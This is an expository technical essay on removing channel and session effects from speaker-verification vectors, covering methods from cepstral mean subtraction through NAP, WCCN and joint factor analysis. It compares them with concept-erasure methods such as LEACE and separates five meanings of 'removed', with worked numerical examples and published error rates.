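# What the removal of channel effects from voice vectors teaches about removing concepts from models

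## Voice vectors, channel effects and the meanings of removal

Speaker verification, which is used in voice log-ins and forensic comparisons, is the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. A system turns each recording into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and compares the vectors. The numbers depend on the speaker but also on the telephone, the microphone, the room and the language, and engineers have tried to remove those other influences since the 1970s. Over the past decade, researchers who work on language and vision models have taken up a closely related problem called concept erasure. They alter a model's internal vectors so that these no longer reveal a chosen attribute, such as the gender of the person in a text. Several of their methods closely resemble the ones used in speech, so the older field offers a long record of what happens after a removal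 that looked complete.

### From a recording to a decision

A verification system begins by cutting the sound into short frames. *Subspace modeling techniques in speech processing* (Burget, 2014) describes the standard scheme, in which a frame typically covers 10 milliseconds and yields a small set of features that summarise how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. The usual features are cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe the shape of that spectrum. Their basic weakness, according to *Speaker Recognition with Session Variability Normalization Based on MLLR Adaptation Transforms* (Stolcke, Kajarekar and colleagues, 2007), is that their overall distribution mixes the effects of the speaker, the channel and the words spoken.

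The next step condenses all the frames into one speaker vector. An early form, the supervector, joins the averages from a statistical model of the recording and can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. The i-vector compresses these into a few hundred. The x-vector comes from an inner layer of a neural network that has learned to tell its training speakers apart. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this development up to recent networks such as ECAPA-TDNN, and stresses that each kind of vector depends on the model and data used to produce it and that none isolates identity from context.

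*End-to-End Text-Dependent Speaker Verification* (2015) describes the rest of the procedure. To enrol, a speaker provides a few utterances, and the system commonly averages their vectors into a speaker model. The system then computes a similarity score between the vector of a new utterance and the model. A simple score is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the utterance.

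A speaker verification system can accept a stranger (a false acceptance) or reject the right person (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At an EER of 5%, the system rejects 5 in 100 genuine pairs and accepts 5 in 100 pairs of strangers; tossing a coin gives 50%. The EER is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold to compute it. But it makes a deployed system look more accurate than it is, because the owner has to set the threshold before taking any calls.

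### One person on two phones

The channel is everything between the speaker's mouth and the stored recording, including the handset, microphone, line and room. A session is one recording occasion, with its channel, its background noise and the state of the speaker, who may be ill, drunk or under stress. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) states that a speaker vector should ideally encode the speaker and discard incidental details such as the microphone and session. This is hard because, as Burget explains, changing the channel often alters the energy of the speech signal more than changing the speaker does.

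In a simplified example, each voice vector has two numbers. The first depends only on the speaker (+1 for Anna, −1 for Ben), and the second depends only on the phone (+2 for a desk phone, −2 for a mobile). Anna is then (1, 2) on the desk phone and (1, −2) on the mobile, and Ben is (−1, 2) on the desk phone. Anna's two calls are 4 units apart, while Anna and Ben on the desk phone are only 2 apart. The cosine score is −0.6 for Anna's two calls and +0.6 for Anna and Ben on the desk phone, so any threshold that matches Anna's mobile call to her desk phone call also matches Ben's call to it. Deleting the second number changes these scores to 1 and −1.

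Real telephones can come close to this. In *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, Heck and Weintraub studied calls from the March 1996 evaluation of NIST, the US standards institute. Telephones of the time contained either a carbon-button or an electret microphone, and the two researchers sorted the trials by microphone type. With two minutes of enrolment speech and 30-second tests, all from male speakers, the EER was 6.0% when enrolment and test calls came from the same telephone number, 5.4% when they came from different numbers but the same type of handset, and 25.9% when the handset types differed. The system had already subtracted the average of the cepstral features, a common remedy for channel effects.

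Their score distributions show where the errors came from. These were likelihood scores from a statistical model, not cosines, but higher still means more alike. The true speaker on the other type of handset scored 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A stranger on the same type of handset scored −0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the stranger outscores the true speaker in roughly one comparison out of four, compared with about one in fifty when the true speaker also uses the matching type of handset. So the reversal in the Anna and Ben example is frequent on real calls, though it is not the average outcome.

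Better voice vectors have reduced channel effects but not eliminated them. On interview speech from NIST's 2008 evaluation, Burget shows an EER below 1% when both recordings came from the same microphone and about 3% when the microphones could differ, for a system that already included channel compensation. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) reach an EER of 0.35% with four-second excerpts from VoxCeleb1-O, a standard benchmark. When they pool the scores from 26 artificially degraded versions of the same recordings, the EER is 1.99%, even after training on simulated codecs, filters and noise of the same kinds. NIST's 2024 evaluation still compared telephone calls with audio from video, and speech in one language with speech in another, as *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025) describes.

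A change of language can make speakers harder to recognize, just as a change of phone can. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) reports that a strong neural system had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.75% on the easiest trials and 5.18% on the hardest. In the hardest trials, the same-speaker pairs were in two different languages and the different-speaker pairs were in the same language.

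Subtracting an average vector still helps in some settings. BN and K (2026), in *Unsupervised Cross-device Speaker Diarization And Linking Through Spatiotemporal Structure*, simulated days at a clinic with a different recorder in each of four rooms, and grouped the visits by speaker. With ECAPA-TDNN vectors, the grouping scored 72.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Subtracting each recorder's average vector raised the score to 87.7. Both scores are optimistic because the clustering threshold came from the true identities, but the gap between them is a reasonable indication of how much information about the recorder current speaker vectors still contain.

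### Concept erasure and the shared mathematics

Concept erasure removes information about a concept from a vector inside a model. For example, the vector that a language model computes for a short biography helps predict the person's profession, which is wanted, and also their gender, which may not be. An eraser is a function that changes the vector to remove the gender information while keeping as much of everything else as possible. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used linear eraser of the same name, gives two main reasons to erase concepts. One is fairness, because a classifier should not use a protected attribute. The other is interpretability, because a researcher can remove a concept to find out how much the model relied on it.

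Channel compensation is the same problem, with the speaker in place of the profession and the phone in place of the gender. In both cases there is a vector *x*, an unwanted attribute *z* and a wanted attribute *w*, and the engineer looks for a function *r* such that *r*(*x*) keeps *w* and loses *z*. The two fields find the directions to delete in slightly different ways. In speech, one can subtract the vectors of two recordings of the same speaker, which cancels the speaker's part and leaves the effects of channel and session. Averaged over many speakers, these differences give the within-speaker covariance, which describes how one speaker's vectors scatter around their mean. An eraser such as LEACE compares averages instead, here those of all desk-phone vectors and all mobile vectors. If Anna and Ben have each used both phones, the two methods give the same direction. Anna's calls differ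 by (0, 4), and so do the phone averages.

The two recipes give different results when *w* and *z* are correlated. Suppose Anna only called from the desk phone and Ben only from the mobile. The phone averages are now (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and deleting the direction between them sends both speakers to zero. The other recipe can't be applied, because nobody used two phones. The recipes also differ in practice, because a verification system normally has to handle speakers, and often phones, that were absent from its training data, whereas an eraser for gender is applied to the same few categories it was trained on.

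Concept erasure and channel removal also have similar uses. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies LEACE to document vectors to improve similarity search, where two texts on one subject in different languages are much like recordings of one speaker on two phones. Among summaries of Swiss court cases, the main direction of variation separated German texts from French ones, and after the erasure the two clusters merged.

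### Five meanings of "removed"

To test whether a vector contains an attribute, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the vector. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) reports such a test for channels, using recordings from six handsets. Probes on three kinds of speaker vector identified the handset far more often than the 16.7% expected from guessing. After a removal, researchers can apply the old probe again or train a new one, called a retrained probe, on the changed vectors. Much of the disagreement over whether a removal worked comes from this choice. "Removed" can mean at least five different things, ranging roughly from weak claims to strong ones.

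*Score stability* means that the attribute disturbs the similarity scores less than before. Speech engineers have mostly worked to this standard, using the EER as evidence. Hosseini-Kivanani deleted 30 directions along which the vectors of one speaker differed between languages, and the EER on the development set fell from 2.70% to 2.18%. The directions came from those same development recordings, so the better guide is the held-out result, where the challenge's evaluation score improved from 8.92 to 8.40. These results show better verification, but they don't show whether a probe could still identify the language. The stronger claims do not imply score stability, since a vector of random numbers contains no information about the phone but is useless for recognising anybody.

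*Fixed-probe failure* means that a particular probe, trained before or during the removal, no longer works. This can easily happen by accident. If we swap the two numbers in each of Anna's and Ben's vectors, a probe that used the second number to predict the phone now gets the speaker number instead. Its accuracy drops to chance even though no information has been removed, and a retrained probe can predict the phone from the first number. Adversarial training, in which an encoder learns its task while making a jointly trained classifier fail, may have the same problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, caution that classifiers trained afterwards may still recover the attribute.

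*Linear guardedness* rules out the swapping trick, at least for linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the coordinates. It holds when no linear probe, retrained or not, has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the logistic loss usually used in training. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to the average vector being identical for every value of the attribute, which can be checked directly. The guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not automatically extend to unseen data. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found a case where it did not. LEACE and several other methods were used to isolate the speaker information in a speech model, and all of them left considerable leakage for new speakers.

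Even when the averages are equal, a good deal of information about the phone can remain. Suppose that one coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 on either phone, but with a standard deviation of 1 on the desk phone and 3 on the mobile, and that both phones are equally common. A linear probe trained with logistic loss ends up with a weight of zero and gives each call a 50% chance of being mobile. But the rule "mobile if the absolute value is above 1.57", the point where the two curves cross, is right for about 88% of desk-phone calls and 60% of mobile calls, or 74% overall. Even the one-sided rule "mobile if the value is above 1.57" is right about 62% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses and not the accuracy of every possible cut-off, so whether linear probes are "at chance" depends on exactly how the term is defined.

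*Nonlinear guardedness* extends the protection to probes of every kind. It requires the vector to be statistically independent of the attribute, which means that the vector's whole distribution, not just its average, is the same for every value of the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) treats protection against all adversaries as the goal of erasure, and finds that earlier methods are still vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries. No finite set of failed probes can establish nonlinear guardedness, since the next probe might succeed. *LEACE* conjectures that protection against a general nonlinear adversary cannot be achieved in practice without either damaging the vector or knowing in detail how the data arose.

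*Permanence* means that neither further training nor later computation can bring the attribute back. If a vector is independent of an attribute, no calculation on that vector alone can recover the attribute. Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee this. If a later layer of the network in effect squared the coordinate in the example above, its average would become 1 on the desk phone and 9 on the mobile, and a linear probe would work again. Further training can also bring the attribute back, because it changes the vectors. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes how an encoder that keeps training behind a frozen LEACE projection can move the private attribute into directions that the projection doesn't remove. The paper's remedy is to refit the eraser every five epochs (passes through the training data).

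None of these five claims settles whether there is conditional leakage, which is what a vector still reveals about the attribute to someone who already knows the task label. He and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays. A diagnosis of collapsed lung by itself makes a chest tube more likely, so the leakage is what the vector reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Such leakage can occur even when the vector and the attribute are fully independent.

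### Stable scores or missing information

Which of these claims matters depends on who might use the leftover information. Attackers of a verification system want to pass for somebody else, and hardly anyone attacks one to learn which handset a customer used. If the handset can still be identified from parts of the vector that don't affect the score, verification works just as well, so score stability is a sensible place for the engineer to stop.

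Erasure for fairness, safety or privacy has to go further. A profession classifier trained on the erased vectors is in effect a retrained probe, and it can use any remaining trace of gender that improves its predictions. When the aim is to keep a model from using a concept at all, the layers after the edit act as the probe, and they are nonlinear. For privacy, He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the sensitive attribute for some of the released vectors, as a hospital would for its own patients, and who can train any kind of probe on those vectors to infer the attribute for everyone else.

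## Subtracting averages and projecting out channel directions, 1974 to 2008

The simplest way to remove a channel's effects needs no training data. It relies on how engineers compute the cepstrum, the compact description of the spectrum that most systems of the period started from. In 1974 Bishnu Atal compared several descriptions of speech on 60 recordings, in which ten speakers each repeated one sentence six times. The cepstrum worked best, identifying the speaker more than 98% of the time from half a second of speech. Furui (1981), in *Cepstral analysis technique for automatic speaker verification*, removed the frequency-response distortions that the transmission system had introduced into telephone speech.

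### Cepstral mean subtraction

Bimbot, Bonastre and colleagues (2004), in *A Tutorial on Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, set out the computation. For each frame, the system measures the energy in a series of frequency bands, takes logarithms, and uses a cosine transform to turn these into a short list of weighted sums. A telephone that passes some frequencies better than others multiplies the energy in each band by some factor. The logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition, and the weighted sums preserve it. If the clean speech in frame *t* has the cepstrum *s*(*t*), a fixed linear filter therefore gives

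*x*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *h*,

with the same vector *h* in every frame. The average over the recording is mean(*s*) + *h*. Cepstral mean subtraction takes this average away from each frame and leaves *s*(*t*) − mean(*s*). The filter has disappeared, and nobody had to know what it was. (Strictly, the filter's factor must also be constant within each band, and its echo must be short compared with a frame.) But mean(*s*) has disappeared as well. That is the speaker's own long-term average, which partly reflects the shape of the vocal tract.

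Murthy, Beaufays and colleagues (1999), in *Robust Text-Independent Speaker Identification over Telephone Channels*, could observe both effects because they had two recordings of each sentence. Thirteen men had read into a close-talking microphone and a telephone at the same time. The system learned each voice from 40 seconds of microphone speech, then had to identify which of the thirteen men was speaking in a new sentence about four seconds long. On the telephone recordings, its error rate was 33% without mean subtraction and 16% with it. On the microphone recordings, which matched the training speech, the error rate with mean subtraction was 5%. Subtraction did some harm there, which Murthy and colleagues attributed to lost information about the vocal tract.

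The length of the recording matters too. In *Cepstral channel normalization techniques for HMM-based speaker verification*, Rosenberg, Lee and Soong (1994) tried three ways of estimating *h* for spoken digit passwords on a telephone network. Verification improved by 30 to 45% overall, with no significant difference between the three methods, and it improved more for longer utterances. This is probably because the average of a short utterance depends heavily on which sounds it contains, so subtracting that average introduces a new error.

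The remaining gap between 16% and 5% comes from channels that aren't fixed linear filters. Background noise adds energy to the speech instead of multiplying it. If one frequency band has an energy of 100 in a loud frame and 1 in a quiet frame, a steady hum with energy 1 raises the logarithm by 0.01 in the loud frame and by 0.69 in the quiet one, so subtracting a single constant can't correct both. Codecs, which compress a call by sending a coarser description of the sound, change each frame in a way that depends on its contents. *The Effects of Several Transmission Systems on an Automatic Speaker Verification System*, a 1979 article from Bell Labs, describes an earlier experiment in which human listeners compared voices that had gone through two kinds of speech coder and were most accurate when both recordings had gone through the same system. If the caller walks from the hall into the kitchen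 halfway through the call, *h* changes, and the average over the whole call doesn't match the channel in either room.

By the 2000s, mean subtraction was only the first of several steps. In *Analysis of feature extraction and channel compensation*, Burget, Matějka and colleagues (2007) added techniques to a system one at a time and tested it on NIST's 2005 and 2006 evaluations. With mean subtraction alone, the EER was 26.6% on the 2005 data and 23.8% on the 2006 data. Adding RASTA, a filter that suppresses slow changes in each feature and so can follow a drifting channel, lowered these to 14.3% and 11.8%. The complete system reached 4.6% and 4.0%. By then RASTA was slightly harmful, since removing it from a nearly identical system lowered the 2005 EER from 4.5% to 4.4%. Burget and colleagues suggest that RASTA, much like mean subtraction, discards slow variation that belongs to the speaker.

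### One long vector per recording

Mean subtraction treats each recording on its own. Later methods used many recordings to learn which differences to ignore, so they needed a single vector for each recording, usually a Gaussian mixture supervector.

A Gaussian mixture model describes the frames of a recording as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own mean, spread and weight. Engineers first fit one such model, the universal background model, to speech from many people. For each new recording, they shift the means towards its frames, moving a mean further if more frames fall near it. Because every recording starts from the same background model, each cloud represents roughly the same kind of sound across recordings, and its mean reflects how that sound comes out for a particular voice on a particular phone. They then join all the means end to end to form the supervector,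 which has 12,288 numbers for a model with 512 clouds and 24 features per frame, and 79,872 for one with 2,048 clouds and 39 features.

*Support vector machines using GMM supervectors for speaker verification* (2006) passes these vectors to a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM finds the flat boundary that separates two sets of points with the widest margin (Campbell, Campbell and colleagues, 2006, *Support vector machines for speaker and language recognition*). In verification, one set comes from the enrolled speaker and the other from a fixed collection of background speakers, who stand in for impostors. The enrolled speaker's set is often a single vector, which gives no information about how that speaker's recordings vary (Campbell and Karam, *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*). If the enrolment call came from a carbon-button handset and most of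 the background calls did not, the SVM may learn to separate handsets as well as people.

### Nuisance attribute projection

Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell (2004), in *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition*, introduced a remedy, nuisance attribute projection or NAP, and the method received a further paper in 2005. NAP borrows the missing information from other people. It assumes that changing the phone moves everybody's vector in similar directions, and that a small number of directions is enough to describe most of the movement. Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, in *Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission*, give the full recipe for their entry in NIST's 2006 evaluation:

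1. Compute a supervector for every session of many speakers who each made several calls. Brümmer and colleagues took about 310 speakers from NIST's 2004 data, most of them with ten or more sessions, because the designers of that collection had deliberately varied the channels.
2. Subtract each speaker's mean vector from that speaker's supervectors, which leaves the differences *d* between sessions.
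3. Average the products *dd*′ over all *N* sessions to get the within-speaker covariance, *W* = (1/*N*) Σ *dd*′. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how widely the differences spread along them, and put the top *k* into a matrix *V*.
4. Replace every supervector *v* with *Pv*, where *P* = *I* − *VV*′.

The last step measures how far *v* extends along each of the *k* directions and subtracts that amount. Projecting a vector a second time changes nothing, so if the SVM was trained on projected vectors, the test vector doesn't need to be projected as well. But Brümmer and colleagues warn that projecting only the test vectors, after training on unprojected ones, does not help. They found *k* by trial and error and typically deleted 40 directions from supervectors of 12,000 to 20,000 numbers.

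In a small example, two speakers each make one call on each of two phones. Speaker A is at (0, 1) on the first phone and (4, 1) on the second, and speaker B is at (1, −1) and (5, −1). A's two calls are 4 units apart, but A and B on the same phone are only 2.24 apart. The speaker means are (2, 1) and (3, −1), and subtracting each speaker's mean from that speaker's calls leaves (−2, 0) and (2, 0) for both speakers. All of the within-speaker variance therefore lies along the first axis, which NAP with *k* = 1 removes. Both of A's calls then land on (0, 1) and both of B's on (0, −1). The speakers are now 2 apart, so a distance threshold of 1 separates same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs.

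The projection also removed the one-unit difference between the speakers along the first axis. That loss is harmless for A and B, but it matters for a third speaker, C, at (3, 1) and (7, 1). On the same phone, C was 3 units from A. After the projection the two are identical, and no later step can separate them.

The recipe doesn't require channel labels. An older technique called feature mapping needed separate models for different channels, and Burget and colleagues used 14 of them, covering several kinds of phone and both sexes. When they added a compensation method based on the same within-speaker directions as NAP, the 14 models no longer helped. Because the recipe doesn't use labels, *W* mixes together everything that differed between one speaker's calls. Besides the channel, Stolcke and colleagues list the speaker's emotional state, speaking style and choice of sounds. *W* can also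 miss an important channel effect. If a speaker made all ten calls from one phone, step 2 subtracts that phone's effect along with the speaker's mean, and those calls contribute nothing about the difference between phones.

### Shrinking directions or weighing them

Within-class covariance normalization, or WCCN, uses the same matrix *W* but shrinks directions instead of deleting them. It replaces the ordinary product *a*′*b* of two vectors with *a*′*W*⁻¹*b*. This is equivalent to dividing each vector's component along each eigenvector of *W* by the standard deviation of the within-speaker differences in that direction. Murthy and colleagues had applied a related idea to models of single frames. They increased the variances of the speaker models by an amount learned from paired recordings, so that a shift caused by the telephone counted for less.

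In the example, *W* has no variance along the second axis, so it has no inverse. If further calls show a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, WCCN halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. A's calls are then at (0, 2) and (2, 2), and B's are at (0.5, −2) and (2.5, −2). A's two calls are 2 apart, while A and B on the same phone are 4.03 apart. A and B still differ by half a unit on the first axis. A and C also still differ, but on the same phone they are only 1.5 apart, which is less than the distance between A's two calls.

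The inverse is routinely missing for real supervectors, because they have many more coordinates than anyone has recordings. *Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Recognition* (Hatch, Kajarekar and Stolcke, 2006) applied WCCN in the part of the space that a principal component analysis could describe and kept the rest with a reduced weight. This lowered the EER by up to 22% and worked substantially better than throwing the rest away.

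Unlike NAP and WCCN, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes into account how far apart different speakers are. It finds the directions *u* that maximize the ratio *u*′*Bu* / *u*′*Wu*, where *B* is the between-speaker covariance, which describes how the speakers' means scatter. For speakers A and B, with the variances just assumed, the ratio is 0.06 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The best direction lies about two degrees off the second axis, because LDA also makes a little use of the speaker difference along the first.

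Lu, Dong and colleagues, in *Analysis of Subspace Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Verification*, explain why LDA was hard to apply to supervectors. Their supervectors had 26,112 coordinates, but their development data had only 4,603 sessions from 310 speakers. With so few sessions, *W* had no inverse, and 310 speakers can define at most 309 directions of speaker difference. They therefore compressed the vectors first. In the smaller space, a rescaled form of LDA becomes a version of WCCN. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that the directions NAP deletes contain considerable information about speakers, especially when the development set is small. That earlier work proposed a discriminant form of NAP, which deletes only directions that vary a lot within speakers and little between them.

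On the male trials of NIST's 2006 evaluation, Lu and colleagues measured an EER of 6.30% without compensation, 5.54% with NAP (60 directions), 5.10% with ordinary WCCN and 5.03% with the compressed version. The last two are practically tied, since they differ by about one of the 1,570 genuine trials. NAP and ordinary WCCN differ by about seven. On much shorter vectors of 1,482 numbers, for which the development data were more adequate, the compressed version beat both NAP and ordinary WCCN by more than 15%.

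### How the gains depended on the training data

Stolcke and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of NAP and WCCN. They used SVMs on vectors of about 20,000 numbers, which recorded how a speech recogniser adjusts its models to fit a speaker. They varied the background speakers the SVM trains against and the recordings used to estimate the within-speaker covariance. Switchboard and Fisher are collections of American telephone calls that predate Mixer, the collection used in the 2004, 2005 and 2006 evaluations. The 2003 data also came from Switchboard. The table gives EERs in per cent for one enrolment call per speaker.

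| Background speakers | Covariance data | WCCN, 2005 | NAP, 2005 | WCCN, 2006 | NAP, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard and Fisher | No compensation | 5.87 | 5.87 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | NIST 2003 | 5.07 | 5.91 | 4.31 | 4.42 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | NIST 2004 | 5.06 | 5.47 | 4.48 | 4.00 |
| NIST 2004 | No compensation | 6.19 | 6.19 | 4.32 | 4.31 |
| NIST 2004 | NIST 2003 | 5.22 | 5.74 | 3.78 | 3.83 |
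| NIST 2004 | NIST 2004 | 5.10 | 5.66 | 3.60 | 3.61 |

The 2006 columns are the fairer test, because Stolcke and colleagues chose the settings of both methods on the 2005 data. WCCN looks clearly better in 2005. In 2006, both methods gain about 16% when the covariance data and background speakers all come from the 2004 data. WCCN's best combination in 2005 was its worst in 2006, with an improvement of only 3.5%. NAP didn't help at all in 2005 when both the covariance data and the background speakers were older.

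Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007), in *NAP and WCCN*, concluded that WCCN is more sensitive to the choice of background speakers and NAP to the choice of covariance data. The 2006 figures for NAP fit this conclusion when each error rate is compared with that of the uncompensated system using the same background speakers. Switching to newer covariance data, with Switchboard and Fisher kept as the background, raised NAP's gain from 5% to 14%. Changing only the background, with the old covariance data, raised it from 5% to 11%. The raw figures seem to contradict the conclusion because they moved more when the background changed, but that change also lowered the error of the uncompensated system. The difference between the gains is modest, but it is consistent with how NAP works, since the covariance data alone determine which directions it deletes.

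Stolcke and colleagues also tested the effect of discarding directions in which their development recordings did not vary. Applying WCCN to only the remaining directions lowered the EER from 5.87% to 5.54% on the 2005 data but raised it from 4.64% to 5.56% on the 2006 data. Restoring the discarded directions at reduced weight brought the 2006 EER down to 4.48%. They suspected that the 2006 data differed because many more of the callers were non-native speakers, though they did not test this. WCCN was also easier to over-tune than NAP. Choosing settings on the 2006 data themselves would have improved WCCN's best figure from 3.60% to 3.45%, but NAP's only from 3.61% to 3.57%.

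Session compensation also helped other kinds of system. In the same comparison, it reduced the EER of an SVM on Gaussian mixture supervectors from 5.56% to 4.21% on the 2006 data. McLaren, Vogt and colleagues (2007), in *A comparison of session variability compensation techniques for SVM-based speaker recognition*, found that NAP combined well with a method that models session effects while fitting the mixture, which suggests that neither method alone accounted for all the session effects. When i-vectors replaced supervectors a few years later, engineers applied WCCN and LDA to them as well.

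### Projection in a curved space

NAP removes linear directions, so it works best when changing phones moves every vector by roughly the same amount. *Nonlinear kernel nuisance attribute projection for speaker verification* (2008) relaxes this assumption with a kernel, a function *k*(*a*, *b*) that equals the dot product of *a* and *b* after a nonlinear map φ takes them into a larger space. For a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between *a* and *b*, that space has infinitely many dimensions and nobody can write out the mapped vectors.

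Kernel principal component analysis avoids the need to. Every nuisance direction in the larger space is a weighted sum of mapped training recordings, so the extent of φ(*a*) along it is a weighted sum of values *k*(*a*, *x*) for training recordings *x*. If *q*₁(*a*), *q*₂(*a*) and so on are these extents for the top nuisance directions, the compensated kernel is

*k*(*a*, *b*) − *q*₁(*a*)*q*₁(*b*) − *q*₂(*a*)*q*₂(*b*) − …

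This is NAP in the larger space, where a straight direction can correspond to a curve among the original vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the EER on NIST's 2006 data was about 11% lower than with linear NAP. Some of the gain may have come from the classifier rather than the removal, since a Gaussian kernel also lets the SVM draw curved boundaries between speakers.

### What the error rates measured

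All these results concern how well a system recognises speakers, so they are evidence only for score stability, the first of the five meanings of "removed".

A probe retrained after WCCN could probably still predict the handset. When *W* has an inverse, WCCN rescales the vectors without losing information, so any linear probe that predicted the handset before has a counterpart, with rescaled weights, that makes the same predictions afterwards. The EER can fall a long way while the vectors keep all their information about the handset.

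NAP destroys information, since the *k* deleted coordinates become zero for every recording. But it ranks directions by their variance, and a probe can use a small effect if it is consistent. Suppose each speaker in the example calls once from each phone over each of two networks, and a third coordinate is 0.1 on the first network and −0.1 on the second, whichever phone the speaker uses. The within-speaker variance is then 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the third, so NAP with *k* = 1 deletes the first axis and keeps the third. A's calls are then at most 0.2 apart, which hardly affects telling A from B, since they are at least 2 apart. But a probe can still identify the network every time from the sign of the third coordinate.

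## Speaker information found in the channel factors, 2003 to 2011

NAP sets the unwanted coordinates to zero, and researchers don't examine them afterwards. In the same years, Patrick Kenny and colleagues at the Centre de recherche informatique de Montréal developed a model that computes a separate list of numbers for the channel, then discards that list. In 2009 Najim Dehak, a doctoral student whom Kenny co-supervised, tested what those numbers contained.

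### Eigenchannels

In *New MAP Estimators for Speaker Recognition* (2003), Kenny, Mihoubi and Dumouchel showed how to adapt a speaker's model to a new telephone line. They wrote the supervector of each recording as the speaker's own supervector plus an offset, and assumed that the offsets came mainly from microphones and lines. From several recordings per speaker, they estimated the covariance of the offsets and kept its 50 leading eigenvectors, the eigenchannels. Kenny's system used these directions to adjust each candidate speaker's model, whereas NAP deletes very similar ones. It looked for the combination of eigenchannels that brought the model closest to the test recording, with a penalty on unusually large offsets, and then measured how well the adjusted model fitted.

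The test used American telephone calls, and the system had to pick the right speaker from eleven candidates of the same sex based on 30 seconds of test speech. With speaker models trained on one call each, it was wrong in 14.8% of trials. Training the speaker models on additional calls lowered the error rate to 8.8%. Using the additional calls to estimate eigenchannels instead, with the speaker models still trained on one call each, lowered it to 4.4%.

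Such a system could go wrong by adjusting too freely. If a combination of eigenchannels can bring Ben's model close to Anna's, then Anna's recording will fit Ben's model well. Kenny and colleagues argued that the method should adapt to the channel and not to the speaker, because it permits only combinations of the offsets found in the training recordings. But phones and speakers can differ along the same direction, as with speaker C in the NAP example. Kenny and colleagues left open the key question of whether one can adapt a general model to a recording's channel without also adapting it to the speaker.

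### Joint factor analysis

The 2003 system estimated its speaker models first and its eigenchannels afterwards. Joint factor analysis, or JFA, put both into one equation for the supervector *M* of a recording:

*M* = *m* + *Vy* + *Ux* + *Dz*

- *m* is the supervector of the universal background model and is the same for every recording.
- *Vy* is meant to hold most of what distinguishes the speaker. The columns of *V*, the eigenvoices, are directions along which speakers typically differ, and *y* contains the speaker factors, often 300 numbers.
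- *Dz* is meant to hold the speaker differences that *V* misses. *D* is diagonal, so it adjusts each coordinate of the supervector separately.
- *Ux* is meant to hold the channel. The columns of *U* are the eigenchannels, and *x* contains the channel factors, often 100 numbers.

The factors *y* and *z* should stay the same across all recordings of one speaker, while *x* changes from call to call. The model assumes that the factors are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

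*Discriminative and Generative Approaches for Long- and Short-Term Speaker Characteristics Modeling* (Dehak, 2009) describes a training algorithm that alternates between estimating the factors from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices from the factors. To train *V*, it pools all of each speaker's recordings, assuming that averaging over many calls cancels the channel effects. It then trains *D* on other recordings, using what *V* leaves unexplained. To train *U*, it subtracts each speaker's supervector from that speaker's recordings and finds the main directions in the remainder. As with NAP, the averaging fails for someone who made all their calls from one phone, and *V* can then include the phone's effects as part of the voice.

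To enrol a speaker, the system estimates all the factors from a recording, keeps *m* + *Vy* + *Dz* and drops *Ux*. At test time, it allows for a channel offset in the new recording before it measures how well the speaker's model fits. The version Dehak used for comparison averages over the possible values of *x* instead of choosing one. In either case, the system uses the channel factors only to account for differences between recordings, not as evidence of who is speaking.

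### Verification from the channel factors alone

Dehak trained a JFA model with 300 speaker factors and 100 channel factors, without the *Dz* term. He then tried to verify speakers from the channel factors *x* alone, using an SVM that compared these factors by their cosine. He reasoned that the EER should be 50% if *x* held only channel information. It was about 20% on English calls by women in NIST's 2006 evaluation.

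The table gives the exact figures and the results for the speaker factors and for a weighted combination of the two scores. The detection cost, NIST's main measure at the time, is a weighted sum of the two error rates, with more weight on false acceptances, so lower values are better.

| Basis of the score | EER, 2006 | Cost, 2006 | EER, 2008 | Cost, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel factors | 20.66% | 0.0723 | 25.7% | 0.0880 |
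| Speaker factors, with WCCN | 1.74% | 0.0123 | 4.21% | 0.0176 |
| Both, combined | 1.74% | 0.0120 | 3.95% | 0.0183 |
| Standard JFA scoring | 1.74% | 0.0121 | 3.68% | 0.0159 |

An EER of 20.66% means the channel factors contain a lot of information about the speaker. If the scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a same-speaker pair outscores a different-speaker pair about 88% of the time. Differences between male and female voices can't explain this, because all the speakers were women.

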